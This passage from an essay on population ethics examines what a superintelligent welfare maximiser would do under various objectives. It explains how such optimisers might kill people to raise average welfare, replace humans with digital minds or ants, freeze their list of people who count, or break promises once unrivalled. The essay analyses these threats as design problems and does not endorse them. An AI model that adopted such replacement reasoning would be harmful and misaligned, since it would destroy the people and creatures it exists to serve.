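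Parfit then changed the example. After 50 years of giving money to save Venice, the man is still alive, but his taste in architecture has changed and he no longer cares about the city. Few people would say he must keep paying for the sake of his former wishes. If we can ignore a living man's wishes because they are in the past, it seems we can ignore a dead woman's too.

One reply is that he changed his mind and she didn't, and that a wish loses its force when its holder gives it up but not when its holder dies. Parfit objected that we lose many wishes without changing our minds about what is worthwhile. As a young man he wanted above all to be a poet. He lost the wish, though he thought no less of poetry, and he found it hard to believe that he still had a strong reason to write poems. A defender could say that Parfit let the wish go willingly, which the ecologist never did.

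This suggests that a workable rule is to drop the wishes people gave up and keep those they died with. But the dead can't revise their wishes in light of new facts. If a disease killed every frog in the wetland, the ecologist might have released her brother from his promise, but the system would have to guess whether she would have.

*Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* asks whether a wish should also count for more if someone held it for longer, a question it says philosophers have largely neglected. Suppose weight is strength multiplied by years. If the ecologist spent 50 years wanting the wetland kept, with a strength of 1, her wish weighs 50. If the developer has wanted to drain it for four years with a strength of 5, his wish weighs 20, so hers prevails. If she had died after ten years of wanting it kept, her wish would have weighed 10 and his would have prevailed. An optimiser using this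 rule could therefore make its task easier by killing people with inconvenient wishes before those wishes gained much weight.

In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen sets out three general positions on past preferences that someone who wants to maximise satisfied preferences could take, and argues that each creates new problems.

### Killing as a way to raise the average

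The question of who counts is most urgent for people who are still alive, because an optimiser might improve its score by killing them. Suppose ten people are alive. Five have a welfare of 8 units a year and five have 2, and the goal is to maximise the average welfare of the living. The average is

(5 × 8 + 5 × 2) / 10 = 5

If the optimiser painlessly kills the five people at 2, the average rises to 8, even though their lives were worth living and the survivors gain nothing. Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, imagines a world where almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year, on a scale where the best that people manage today is 10. Maximising the average would still require killing a man who has only 900, because he is below the average.

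The verdict changes if the calculation still includes the dead in some way. Suppose all ten people are 40 and would otherwise live to 80, with the same welfare every year.

| What the optimiser maximises | Score if it kills nobody | Score if it kills the five |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly welfare of the living | 5 | 8 |
| Average welfare per whole life | 400 | 360 |
| Average yearly welfare of everyone alive at the time of the choice, with the dead at 0 | 5 | 4 |
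| Average yearly welfare of the living, minus 1 for each thwarted wish to live | 5 | 3 |

Counting whole lives rules out killing the five because their lives would still count, each worth 80 units instead of 160. Hurka shows that this rule goes wrong in other cases. If people so far have had lives worth 100,000 units, and a change in the climate means that future lives will be worth only 90,000, the rule implies that everybody should stop having children and let humanity die out. Parfit observed that the value of having a child would also depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which seems irrelevant.

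Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, tries to avoid this by working out a separate average for each period and adding the averages. The Egyptians then no longer affect the value of a child born today. But if each life counts in every year it lasts, this rule can still favour an early death. Suppose one person lives for 80 years and has a life worth 90. Another could live for 80 years with a life worth 50, or die at 70 with a life worth 48. The longer life gives a total of 80 × 70 = 5,600, while the early death gives 70 × 69 + 10 × 90 = 5,730. Grill avoids this by counting each life only in the period when it begins, so that dying early can't remove anyone from a later average.

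Counting everyone alive at the time of the choice fits well with Nagel's account, which compares what happens to the five with the lives they would have had. But a child born the next day wouldn't be counted, and the optimiser could kill her without lowering its score. Designers could update the list of people who count before every choice, as Moret proposed, but the system's goal would then keep changing. A system able to rewrite itself would serve the people on its current list better by freezing it permanently, and the people alive on one day would then determine the whole future.

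The thwarted-wish rule spares the five because killing them all raises the average by 3 but incurs a total penalty of 5. Any penalty above 0.6 per person would be enough here. The rule doesn't protect anyone who has no wish to go on living. This group may include babies and frogs, and would include a person whom the system had talked out of wanting to live.

This rule also works only if people's wishes still count after they die. If the system ignored the wishes of the dead, killing the five would leave no thwarted wishes to subtract. Designers who want this protection therefore have to accept something close to Pitcher's view, at least for people the system itself might kill. They could do so without counting the wishes of people who died long before the system existed.

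An optimiser that maximised total instead of average welfare would also spare the five, since killing them would cut the yearly total from 50 to 40. But it might still kill them if it could replace them with happier people.

### People who might live again

Some people have arranged to have their bodies preserved at very low temperatures when they die, in the hope that future medicine can bring them back. Nobody knows whether this practice, called cryonics, will ever work. Arbital includes cryonics patients in CEV's base if they can be brought back, since they would be present in the future that the system shapes.

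The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes reviving something from restoring its life. A frozen embryo still has the capacity to live, so warming it revives it. A machine that repaired a corpse molecule by molecule would restore a life that had ended. Advocates of cryonics argue that a patient isn't fully dead while the brain still holds the information that made them who they were. By that test, whether some patients are dead depends on what the best possible technology could recover, and designers may not know the answer when they choose the base.

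How the objective counts people would also affect whether a superintelligence revived frozen patients. If it maximised the average welfare of the living, it would have a reason not to revive anyone likely to be less happy than average. On Nagel's account, a patient left frozen would lose years of good life, even though she would never know it.

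## Whether a maximiser of all sentient welfare would keep existing beings

An optimiser that maximises the total welfare of all sentient beings counts the frogs in the wetland, the people who want to drain it, and any AI system that can feel. But it can count a being's welfare without having any reason to keep that being alive. If the energy that sustains the frogs and the people would produce more welfare in other minds, the optimiser would increase the total by killing them and making those minds instead.

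On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more welfare, summed over everyone in it. Suppose that each human and each digital mind has 1 unit of welfare a year, and that the same resources can support either one human or 1,000 digital minds. Moving the resources from the human to the digital minds adds 999 units of welfare a year. If the human would have lived another 40 years, painlessly killing the human loses 40 units, and the digital minds add 40,000 over the same period.

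This replacement argument has three premises. First, a unit of welfare counts the same whoever has it, even if that being would otherwise never have existed. Second, there could be minds that turn resources into welfare more efficiently than people and animals do. Third, resources are scarce enough that keeping existing minds means having fewer new ones, which is true for any optimiser that can use all the resources it has.

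Earth receives such a tiny part of the Sun's output that an optimiser with even a slight separate concern for existing life might well spare it, but the total view includes no such concern. The gain is 999 units whether the optimiser controls one planet or a billion galaxies, and a strict maximiser takes every gain. Under the total view, as under the objective h + 0.99n in the land example, the last unit of something is never worth more than the first, so a human's welfare doesn't count for more when hardly any humans are left.

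### Replaceable animals and irreplaceable persons

Replacement is an old topic in the ethics of farming. In the National Humanities Center's *Taking Life* (2011), Peter Singer describes what he calls the replaceability argument, a defence of meat eating that food writers such as Michael Pollan and Hugh Fearnley-Whittingstall have revived. According to this argument, a farmer who kills a contented hen makes up for the loss by raising another, as long as the new hen's life is as pleasant as the rest of the old hen's would have been. *Against Animal Replaceability* points out that better ways of raising and killing animals could easily meet this condition.

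Singer says that whether a utilitarian has to accept the argument depends on whose good counts. On the total view, creating a happy hen adds welfare just as letting one live does. On the prior existence view, we should maximise the welfare only of beings who already exist or will exist whatever we do, so a new hen's life can't make up for the loss of the old one's.

Singer thought that self-conscious beings are harder to replace, because killing them thwarts their preferences about the future. He treated these preferences somewhat like debts. As a commenter on the forum post *Humans are utility monsters* explains, it is good to pay a debt we already have, but there is nothing good about running up new debts to pay them. If somebody kills the ecologist, her wish to see next spring's frogs stays unfulfilled, even if we create a new ecologist whose wishes all come true.

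This protects the ecologist only from replacement by an equal. In a reply to commentators for the National Humanities Center (2011), Singer agreed that credits can outweigh such debits, and conceded that his argument doesn't rule out killing one being to make room for another with a much better life. Other philosophers doubt that he established even the protection against equal replacement. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that the debt view is untenable. *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?* (2016) argues that Singer can't exclude cases where satisfying a self-conscious being's stronger preferences requires killing. A superintelligence that can make 1,000 minds for each one it kills would not be offering an equal exchange, so Singer's concession is enough to put the ecologist in danger.

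### Minds that get more from each unit of energy

Nozick imagined "utility monsters", beings who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than the rest of us lose. Utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing all of us to them, which he thought counted against the theory. Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as worthwhile as the best human life, but he saw that a huge population, which is easy to imagine, can have the same effect.

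Shulman and Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds could need less energy than humans and multiply faster. In their example, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month runs ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as many months of life. Software is also quick to copy, so a few such minds could soon become billions.

Each digital mind might also be happier than we are. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, whereas no single meal brings a comparable benefit, so evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Engineers could remove that imbalance, along with the boredom that dulls our pleasures. If welfare means getting what one wants, they could build a mind whose only desire is already satisfied, such as that there be at least fourteen stars. Shulman and Bostrom also mention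 that a digital mind could think thousands of times faster than a human, but the hardware needed grows roughly in proportion to speed at first, so speed may add little welfare per unit of resources.

They conclude that, on a simple utilitarian view, once such minds exist we ought to give them everything and let humanity perish, unless humans are still useful. They don't endorse this view. Their case that these minds are possible is fairly strong in one respect, because only one of the many routes to creating them has to work. But every route assumes that a digital mind can have welfare, which nobody has shown.

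The new minds would be no safer from replacement than the old ones. A company can delete a digital mind and immediately run the newest edition on the same hardware, and a maximiser would have the same reason to do so whenever it found a better design. The best design probably wouldn't be the size of a human mind either. The highest total welfare would come from vast numbers of tiny minds if welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, and from a few giant minds if it grows faster. Human-sized minds would be best only if welfare per unit of resources happened to peak at about our size.

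*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom blur the difference between one mind that outweighs a human and many minds that do so together. The difference matters to someone who thinks we should compare claims one person at a time. In the example with 1,000 digital minds, none of them has a stronger claim than the human they replace. On the total view, this is irrelevant because only the sum of welfare matters.

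Giving up the total view doesn't necessarily protect existing beings. Hong (2024) shows in *Group prioritarianism* that most well-known ways of ranking populations favour replacing a happy human with ten digital minds, each with 100 times the human's welfare.

| What the optimiser maximises | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 100 | 1,099 |
| Average welfare | 1 | 10.1 |
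| Sum of the square roots of each being's welfare | 100 | 199 |
| Total welfare, minus 0.5 for each being | 50 | 1,044.5 |

The sum of square roots is a form of prioritarianism, which gives more weight to gains for those who are badly off. It reduces the new minds' advantage but doesn't remove it. Subtracting a fixed amount for each being is meant to avoid filling the world with barely happy lives, but the new minds are far happier than that. The score rises with each exchange, and after 100 exchanges no humans are left. Hong notes that capping the value of each life at the best human level fails too, because ten minds at the cap still count for more than one.

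### Ants that outweigh people

The replacement doesn't have to be more intelligent than we are. In *Moral value for sentient animals*, Roger Dearnaley says he spent much of a year trying to design an ethical system that gave animals moral weight of their own, and concluded that it was practically impossible with foreseeable technology. Earth has roughly 20 quadrillion ants, or about 2.5 million for each person. If every ant counts as much as a person, human welfare is a negligible share of the total.

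An ant needs only about a ten-millionth of the resources a human needs, so a superintelligence that gave each ant and each human equal weight could support ten million ants in place of each person. In the longer term, it would therefore reduce the human population to zero, or to about 100 if it had a rule against extinction. It would then replace the ants with something even smaller.

The obvious remedy is to give each ant less weight. Dearnaley tried making a being's weight proportional to the logarithm of the number of its synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Humans have about 10¹⁴ synapses and ants about 10⁸, so a human gets 14 units and an ant gets 8, which hardly helps. The table shows the results of this and other weights, assuming eight billion people.

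| Weight of one ant (human = 1) | All ants relative to all humans | Ants relative to humans, per unit of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 8/14 (logarithm of synapses) | 1,400,000 | 5,700,000 |
| One millionth (number of synapses) | 2.5 | 10 |
| One ten-millionth (resources used) | 0.25 | 1 |
| One hundred-millionth | 0.025 | 0.1 |

The middle column matters to someone choosing whom to rescue from a disaster today. The last column matters more to a superintelligence, because it can change how many humans and ants there are. If the value in that column is above 1, it replaces humans with ants. If the value is below 1, it replaces ants with humans, except for any ants that are useful. It has no preference only when the value is exactly 1. Dearnaley points out that keeping the value there would mean working out the resource needs of tens of millions of species, many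 undiscovered, and repeating the work whenever the available resources changed.

Dearnaley also considers letting each individual's weight fall as its species becomes more numerous. If each of P ants had a weight proportional to 1/√P, the species as a whole would count for √P, so four times as many ants would count for only twice as much. This has the same effect as the logarithm in the land example, so the optimiser stops before anybody disappears. Dearnaley calls such adjustments fudge factors. He would rather let animals count only through human concern until a society has the technology to look after them all. In Dearnaley and Herd's *After Alignment*, Seth Herd agrees that he can see no alternative to giving only humans votes if we want humans to survive. Their conclusion seems too strong, because an objective can value both species while giving each additional member less weight.

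Dearnaley's equal counting also assumes that the gap between the worst and best lives is as large for an ant as for a human. Singer's principle that equal interests deserve equal consideration doesn't imply this, because an ant's pleasures may be extremely faint. Even so, insects' combined interests could outweigh humanity's. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, consider it a reasonable scientific view that many insects can feel at least a millionth as much pleasure and pain as a human. With about 10¹⁹ insects alive, their interests would then outweigh ours by more than 1,000 to one.

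The philosopher Jeff Sebo accepts what he calls the "rebugnant conclusion", that if ants would enjoy more total pleasure than humans, we should choose the ants, other things being equal. He gives practical reasons for keeping humans for now. Insects might need our help to have good lives, and we might one day settle the galaxy and create far more happy beings than Earth could hold. He expects the best population to eventually consist of beings much smaller or much larger than us. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think readers should either take such conclusions seriously or reject the principles behind them, but don't say which.

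Someone who rejects the principles has to explain why a person should outweigh so many ants. The usual answer is that humans have richer minds. *Humans are utility monsters* replies that this makes us the utility monsters, since nobody planning a dam adds up the losses of all the squirrels in the valley. The same answer would let a mind much richer than ours outweigh us. Counting every being above some level of richness equally would avoid this, but it would be suspiciously convenient if that level fell between humans and all other animals. Even then, 1,000 digital minds just above that level would outweigh a smaller number of humans.

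### Whether humans should make way

In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) pose what they call the Difficult Question: if we could replace humans with something superior in every morally relevant respect, and all humans would die, should we do it? They ask the same question about all life on Earth. They think the difficulty has little to do with our being human, because someone who valued only other species would be just as troubled by the version about all life. They are drawn to both answers. It seems good to make things better and wrong to favour a species just because it is ours, but humanity's death also seems an immense loss, and it seems unfair to ask people to bring about the deaths of everyone they love.

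Philosophers have usually raised this worry about negative utilitarianism, which holds that we should only minimise suffering. Since the 1950s, critics have objected that it would tell us to destroy the world if we could. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that ordinary utilitarians cannot fairly make this objection, because their own theory also approves of killing everyone in some cases. In one, Suboptimal Earth, somebody can kill everyone and replace them with beings whose total welfare is slightly greater. In another, Suboptimal Paradise, the victims live in a world with no suffering. Knutsson quotes a similar point that Dale Jamieson made in 1984, and says the academic literature has barely mentioned it since.

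Ordinary utilitarianism can imply that killing is right even when it increases suffering. If the world contains 100 units of happiness and 60 of suffering, its total welfare is 40. A replacement with 1,000 units of happiness and 900 of suffering has a total of 100, so a maximiser of total welfare would choose it. Someone who wanted only to reduce suffering would reject the replacement. Knutsson is attracted to the idea that only suffering matters, and he finds killing people to create happiness more objectionable than killing them to prevent suffering. Readers who value happiness more than he does may disagree, but they still have to explain why Suboptimal Paradise isn't a problem for their view.

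AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that the danger is already practical, because many people who shape AI lean towards total utilitarianism. It cites a guess by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of people working in AI would accept the end of humanity because they expect AI to be morally better than us, and about another 5% because they expect it to be fitter to survive. In the essay's scenario, the public votes to keep humans in charge, but some utilitarians release AIs to take control anyway, accepting a risk of extinction for the sake of enormous future welfare.

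The philosophical part of this argument is sound, since the total view does favour replacement if its premises are true. The evidence about people is much weaker. Critch's figures are one researcher's estimates, and much of the rest is personal and professional links to effective altruism. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. Its proposed alternative, Eigenism, weights each being's welfare by how closely connected we are to it, which explains why parents may favour their own children. But an AI that followed the same rule might consider other AIs its closest relations, and the rule would give little weight to a frog in an unknown wetland, since nobody is closely connected to it.

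### Reasons that a strict maximiser could accept

A strict maximiser of total welfare can accept any reply showing that keeping existing beings raises the total, and Knutsson lists several. Using an AI to kill everyone might go wrong, which could prevent a vast number of happy lives or even cause vast suffering. Others might also be less willing to cooperate with someone prepared to do it. Knutsson thinks a careful and peaceful approach is plausibly best for a utilitarian building advanced AI.

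But these reasons hold only while the risks remain. In the forum thread *How do most utilitarians feel about replacement thought experiments*, a reply calls it "monomaniacal and overconfident" to refuse to leave existing beings anything, and adds that even fully convinced consequentialists would have wanted to commit in advance to leaving them something. Knutsson answers with the case of a ruler so powerful that nobody else's cooperation matters. A superintelligence without rivals would be in the same position. To win support, its designers might have promised that it would spare people, but once it had control, keeping the promise would no longer add to total welfare, unless they had built the promise into its goal.

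Utilitarians also argue that good people should follow firm moral rules instead of calculating each time, because people easily miscalculate. Knutsson replies that this changes how people should make decisions, not which acts are right. If killing everybody would be best, utilitarianism still implies that somebody should do it. The case for firm rules is also weaker for a mind that rarely miscalculates.

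Even a maximiser that doubts whether digital minds can feel could favour them over humans. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they feel anything. A unit of resources spent on them then has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, compared with 1 if spent on the human. Spending it on the human has the higher expected value only if the chance is below one in 1,000. Baum and Owe point out that if an AI tried to maximise happiness and by mistake filled the universe with smiley faces, a preserved Earth would still have some value. That is a good reason to preserve Earth for anyone who wants to avoid losing everything, but a maximiser of expected welfare would accept the risk.

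The maximiser might still wait to replace people with machines if it was unsure which machines were conscious. People can describe what they feel, so it could learn from studying them, and a mistake would be much easier to correct while some conscious beings remained. This is a reason to keep some people until the question is settled, but not to keep all of them or to keep any afterwards.

### Changing what the maximiser adds up

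Designers could give the maximiser a goal other than total welfare. Under the prior existence view, for example, it would count only the welfare of beings who already exist or will exist whatever the maximiser does. Creating 1,000 digital minds would then add nothing to the score, and killing the ecologist would lower it.

This protects her, but not her successors. The optimiser would have no reason to prefer human children to digital minds in the next generation, so it could let everybody live out their lives and then leave the planet to machines. The frogs would be gone within a few years. Some people would welcome a peaceful version of this. Knutsson quotes the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who hopes that humanity will step down in favour of happier beings and imagines a night sky in which every light is a blissful robot. (Knutsson knows of no place where Tännsjö recommends killing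 anyone to get there.)

The prior existence view also stops protecting people once somebody else has created the digital minds. Those minds then exist too, and as Shulman and Bostrom observe, the special reasons for favouring existing people no longer apply. An optimiser that added up the welfare of everyone alive would send its resources to the digital minds. Whether humans survive could therefore depend on whether any company had made such minds before the optimiser started.

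Stricter versions of the idea have other problems. On one version, which Hong considers, one world can be better than another only if it is better for some particular person. This blocks the conclusion that replacing existing beings makes the world better, but it usually implies that worlds with different inhabitants can't be ranked. Suppose that using up a natural resource gives people today a welfare of 110 and future people 50, while conserving it gives 100 to people today and 100 to a different set of future people. On this view, using up the resource isn't worse, because nobody who lives with the damage would otherwise have existed.

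The designers could instead subtract something whenever the optimiser thwarts a wish to go on living. But any finite penalty fails if enough new minds are possible, as Singer's concession implies. The designers could avoid this by treating wishes strictly as debts, so that a new being adds nothing at best and makes the world worse if even one of its wishes goes unfulfilled. The commenter who explained the comparison with debts says Singer rejected this view because it would make voluntary human extinction a good outcome. The view also gives little protection to a frog, which may have no wishes about its future.

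Hong's own proposal applies diminishing returns to groups instead of individuals. He adds up welfare within each group, takes the square root, and then adds the groups together. If humans get x% of all resources and digital minds get y%, and digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient, the optimiser maximises

√x + √(1,000y), with x + y = 100

With a square root, humans would get about 0.1% of everything, which could be an enormous amount. With a logarithm, they would get half. A strict maximiser can follow either rule, because it is still maximising a function of welfare.

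The shares depend on how we draw the groups. If frogs counted as a separate group, the logarithmic version would give humans, frogs and digital minds a third each. If every sentient being belonged to one group, the rule would match the total view. Hong offers only a rough test for drawing groups, which is that a distinction should help to explain large differences in welfare. His rule also protects humanity as a group but not its individual members. Because it adds up welfare within each group, the optimiser could replace the people alive today with happier people, as long as it stayed within the human share.

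An optimiser could also follow the idealised wishes of all sentient beings instead of maximising their welfare. Moret, who favours this approach, thinks it highly implausible that they would choose to die and make room for others. A commenter on *Humans are utility monsters* offers some support. He notes that the most efficient way to satisfy preferences would be to kill everyone and make creatures who want easier things, and he takes our horror at this as evidence that we value who exists as well as how satisfied they are.

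Most people would probably refuse to be replaced, though some might accept it on reflection. AI Frontiers reports that the computer scientist Rich Sutton, asked about extinction, said he thought it would be acceptable if humans really were holding back the universe. Dearnaley worries that a system extrapolating human wishes would learn from moral philosophers who favour counting all sentient beings equally. If extrapolation led people to the total view, the system would still replace existing beings. Otherwise, it would spare people because they wanted to live, and a frog's safety would depend on whether the system counted the frog's wishes too.

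### Rights and a reserved Earth

Rights protect people more directly, by forbidding the optimiser to kill them however much welfare that would create. An optimiser that follows such a rule is no longer a strict maximiser, since it must sometimes choose an outcome it scores lower than an alternative.

A right not to be killed also doesn't guarantee the means to live. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a government that pays everybody a basic income. If digital minds have an equal claim to it and multiply quickly, each payment soon falls below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead spends money wherever it does the most good, it will fund a year of life for a digital mind before a day for a human. Humans would need a protected share, limits on how fast digital minds can multiply, or both. Shulman and Bostrom think such limits could be fair, because we would presumably restrict human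 reproduction too if people could make a baby every few minutes out of garden waste.

Moral uncertainty is perhaps the best argument for a protected share. Suppose that designers have 90% confidence in the total view and 10% in a view on which humanity's survival matters most. They could give everything to digital minds, or reserve 0.01% for humans. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the reserve would be about 99.99% as good as possible on the total view, and perhaps 90% as good as possible from an ordinary human point of view. If each view scores outcomes from 0 to 100, giving everything to digital minds has an expected score of

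0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90

while keeping the reserve scores

0.9 × 99.99 + 0.1 × 90 ≈ 99

The result depends on putting both views on the same scale. If the designers compare raw amounts of welfare instead, the reserve might reduce welfare by 10²⁰ units on the total view, while losing humanity would reduce it by 10¹² units on the other. A one-in-a-million chance that the total view is true would then be enough to rule out the reserve. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some ways of handling moral uncertainty lead to this conclusion, but find it more plausible to set something aside for existing people. A maximiser certain of the total view would have no such doubts, so the designers would have to put their own into its objective.

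Baum and Owe propose preserving Earth and its surroundings for the life already here, and optimising the rest of the universe for whatever has most moral value. The Sun is one of at least 100 billion stars in our galaxy, which is one of at least 100 billion galaxies, so even reserving the whole galaxy might give up very little. Bostrom made a similar suggestion in 2014. Baum and Owe also think this division could prevent a war between people who want to preserve humanity and people who want to replace it. They admit they can't definitively refute someone who insists on optimising Earth as well.

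Baum and Owe note that the same question would arise again beyond the boundary. An AI that had filled nearby space with excellent minds might later discover how to make better ones, and would have to decide whether to replace the existing ones. They suggest leaving those minds alone too and using the new design only further out. They would also preserve any other inhabited planets.

AI Frontiers objects that a reserve would leave humans in a terrarium, and that utilitarians would probably give up the reserve if they had to choose between humans and the rest of the universe. This is a fair objection to a reserve that rests only on goodwill. Shulman and Bostrom see the problem too, and suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the agreement. They compare protecting humans this way to protecting the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family, but aren't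 sure it is right to design a mind to consent.

Baum and Owe propose reserving Earth for all the life on it, including the wetland's frogs and reeds. In the division Shulman and Bostrom use as an example, the 0.01% goes to humans, who could still drain the wetland.

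## Wild animals and living things that cannot feel

Reserving Earth for the life already on it, as Baum and Owe propose, would save the wetland but might not help the frogs much, because most of them die as tadpoles. If wild lives usually contain more suffering than pleasure, an optimiser that kept the wetland exactly as it is would prolong a great deal of suffering. It would have to change the wetland for the animals to live well.

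### Thousands of eggs and two survivors

Suppose a pair of fish lays 5,000 eggs over its lifetime, and the number of fish in the lake stays about the same from one generation to the next. On average, two of the young survive to replace their parents and the other 4,998 die before they breed. If four survived instead, the population would double every generation and be about a million times larger after 20 generations. No lake could hold that many fish, so nearly all the young die early however pleasant the lake is.

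In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a science of animal enjoyment and suffering, and listed how many young various species produce as evidence of how animals feel. A bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in a brood, and an eastern oyster at least half a million in a spawning. Ng argued that an animal that starves or is killed by a predator before it can mate probably suffers more than it enjoys.

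In his example, each adult has ten young. Three survive and have a lifetime welfare of 2 each, while seven die early with a welfare of −1 each, so the total is

3 × 2 − 7 × 1 = −1

If each adult had only five young and two survived, the total would be +1. Fewer births would improve the total even if no individual's life got better.

*Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes* (Horta, 2010) applies this reasoning to cod in the Gulf of Maine. Horta assumes a million adults that each lay two million eggs, a one-in-ten chance that an egg becomes a young fish, a one-in-ten chance that the young fish can feel, and ten seconds of suffering before it dies. One round of spawning then produces an expected 2 × 10¹¹ seconds of suffering, or more than 6,300 years. If half the adults are male and lay no eggs, the figure should be about half that.

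The total comes from a million adults, and half of it, divided among them, is about 28 hours each. If an adult cod has more than 28 hours' worth of equally intense net pleasure between one spawning and the next, pleasure outweighs suffering on Horta's assumptions. He chose those assumptions to be cautious, and without the two one-in-ten discounts each adult would need about 116 days' worth. Horta considered the objection that such short lives contain little suffering, but thought there were too many early deaths for it to succeed. Whether pleasure outweighs suffering depends just as much, though, on what it is like to be an adult cod, which nobody knows.

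### A mistake in the evolutionary argument

Ng also gave a more theoretical argument that natural selection produces more suffering than enjoyment overall, a conclusion he called the Buddhist Premise. Enjoyment rewards animals for doing things that help them reproduce, and suffering punishes them for doing things that don't. Both use up energy and tissue, and he assumed that each further unit of feeling uses up more than the last.

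In *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, Groff and Ng (2019) found an error in the proof. If n animals fail to reproduce for every one that succeeds, and each success brings enjoyment E and each failure brings suffering S, then suffering predominates when nS is greater than E. Ng had seen that S falls as n rises. When more animals fail, a capacity for intense suffering is a greater burden on the species, so selection favours milder suffering. He thought this effect was too small to reverse the result, but it can be large enough.

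In the model, selection settles at the point where

n × E′ = S′

where E′ is the extra enjoyment that one more unit of cost would produce, and S′ is the extra suffering. Groff and Ng's counterexample is a feeling whose strength equals its cost to the power of ¾. With ten failures per success, each failure then involves only a thousandth as much suffering as a success involves enjoyment, and all ten together involve a hundredth as much. The table shows how the ratio of total suffering to total enjoyment changes with the power.

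| Strength of feeling | 10 failures per success | 1,000 failures per success |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the power of ¼ | 4.6 | 100 |
| Cost to the power of ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Cost to the power of ¾ | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

All three rows satisfy Ng's original assumption that further feeling takes more and more resources. Groff and Ng proved that suffering must predominate if the square of the function also has diminishing returns, which is a stronger condition. The first row meets it and the last one doesn't. Nobody has measured the real function, but Groff and Ng thought it might be logarithmic, as perception often is. In that case either enjoyment or suffering could predominate, but the balance would shift towards suffering in animals with more intense feelings.

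The correction also weakens the argument from egg numbers, because a hatchling with thousands of doomed siblings may suffer very little. But the new result doesn't show that enjoyment predominates, according to *How much do wild animals suffer*, a forum post about the correction. The model also assumes that feelings evolved as rewards and punishments, and Groff and Ng admit that it would be less informative if feelings mainly regulate mood or direct attention.

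Browning and Veit, in *Longtermism and Animals*, accept that suffering is widespread in the wild but doubt that it outweighs pleasure. Veit (2025), in *The Role of Emotional Suffering in the Animal Kingdom*, adds that they claimed only that the bleak view lacks empirical support, not that wild lives are wonderful. He argues that fear and even something like depression can be useful, since an animal that meets a predator whenever it leaves its burrow is safer if it loses the will to go out. He concedes that this doesn't make the animal's life good, because selection favours animals that reproduce, whether or not they are happy.

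More data might not settle the matter, because people also disagree about what it would take for pleasure to outweigh suffering. The draft paper *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* gives the example of a turtle enjoying her food. Some people think pleasure like hers can make up for the early deaths of her siblings, while others think no amount of pleasure can make up for burning alive in a wildfire.

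### Preserve it, improve it, end it or spread it

An optimiser could have any of four aims for wild nature. Suppose that the animals in the wetland have a combined welfare of either −10 or +10 a year, that a successful programme to reduce their suffering would add 15, and that spreading wildlife means making nine copies of the wetland on other planets.

| Aim | Yearly total if wild lives are bad | Yearly total if wild lives are good |
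|---|---|---|
| Preserve it | −10 | +10 |
| Reduce suffering within it | +5 | +25 |
| End it | 0 | 0 |
| Spread it to other planets | −100 | +100 |

For someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely, preserving wildlife, ending it and spreading it each have an expected total of zero. Reducing suffering has an expected total of +15, but only under the example's assumption that it works.

**Preserving it.** An optimiser that aimed to preserve the wetland would protect the water, the reeds and the herons, and would let tadpoles keep dying every year. Groff and Ng think that people who care about animals can reasonably support ordinary conservation while researchers find out more. People can revise that policy later, but an optimiser with preservation as its fixed objective would continue it even if research showed that most of the animals were miserable. The system would also have to decide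 which state of the wetland to preserve, because wetlands naturally fill with silt and turn into woodland.

Horta suggests reducing suffering in the wild by feeding animals in harsh winters and curing their diseases. He notes that people already intervene in nature to grow food or save a species, so it is inconsistent to object only when the purpose is to help animals. These measures would help individuals, but they wouldn't change how many die young. If a pair of fish still lays 5,000 eggs in a lake that is still full, 4,998 of the young will die from one cause or another. Ng therefore considered reducing birth rates, though he thought this would need huge advances in science and urged extreme caution about disturbing the biosphere.

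His caution seems justified. The American conservationist Aldo Leopold described mountains where people had killed the wolves, expecting more deer to survive. More did, but they stripped the slopes of everything they could eat and then starved. Browning and Veit say people are notoriously bad at changing ecosystems without causing harm elsewhere. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at it, though it might have to learn by experimenting on real animals.

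An optimiser might also find it easier to change the animals than their surroundings. Browning and Veit discuss spreading helpful genes through wild populations, giving animals drugs, and stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains. They also mention proposals to engineer animals that feel nothing. This last option would be ideal for an optimiser told only to reduce suffering. A wetland could look the same as it does now, full of frogs that croak and flee from herons without feeling anything. Browning and Veit object that such animals couldn't enjoy anything either. Removing only the bad feelings may not be possible. Veit argues that animals need both good and bad feelings to weigh risks against rewards.

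O'Brien raises a moral problem with interventions that change which animals come into existence. He argues that people who cause animals to exist, knowing that those animals will suffer and harm others, become responsible for those harms. Their duties to the animals are then a matter of justice rather than kindness. A programme to change birth rates would make the people running it responsible in this way for almost every animal born afterwards.

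If wild lives are bad on balance, draining the wetland raises the total from −10 to 0. Some writers conclude that it can be right to destroy habitats for the animals' own sake, reasoning that Tyler John and Jeff Sebo call the logic of the logger. The obvious objection is that animals try very hard to stay alive. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* compares wild animals to orphans. We can think it wrong to conceive a child we plan to abandon without thinking that anyone should kill the orphans who already exist.

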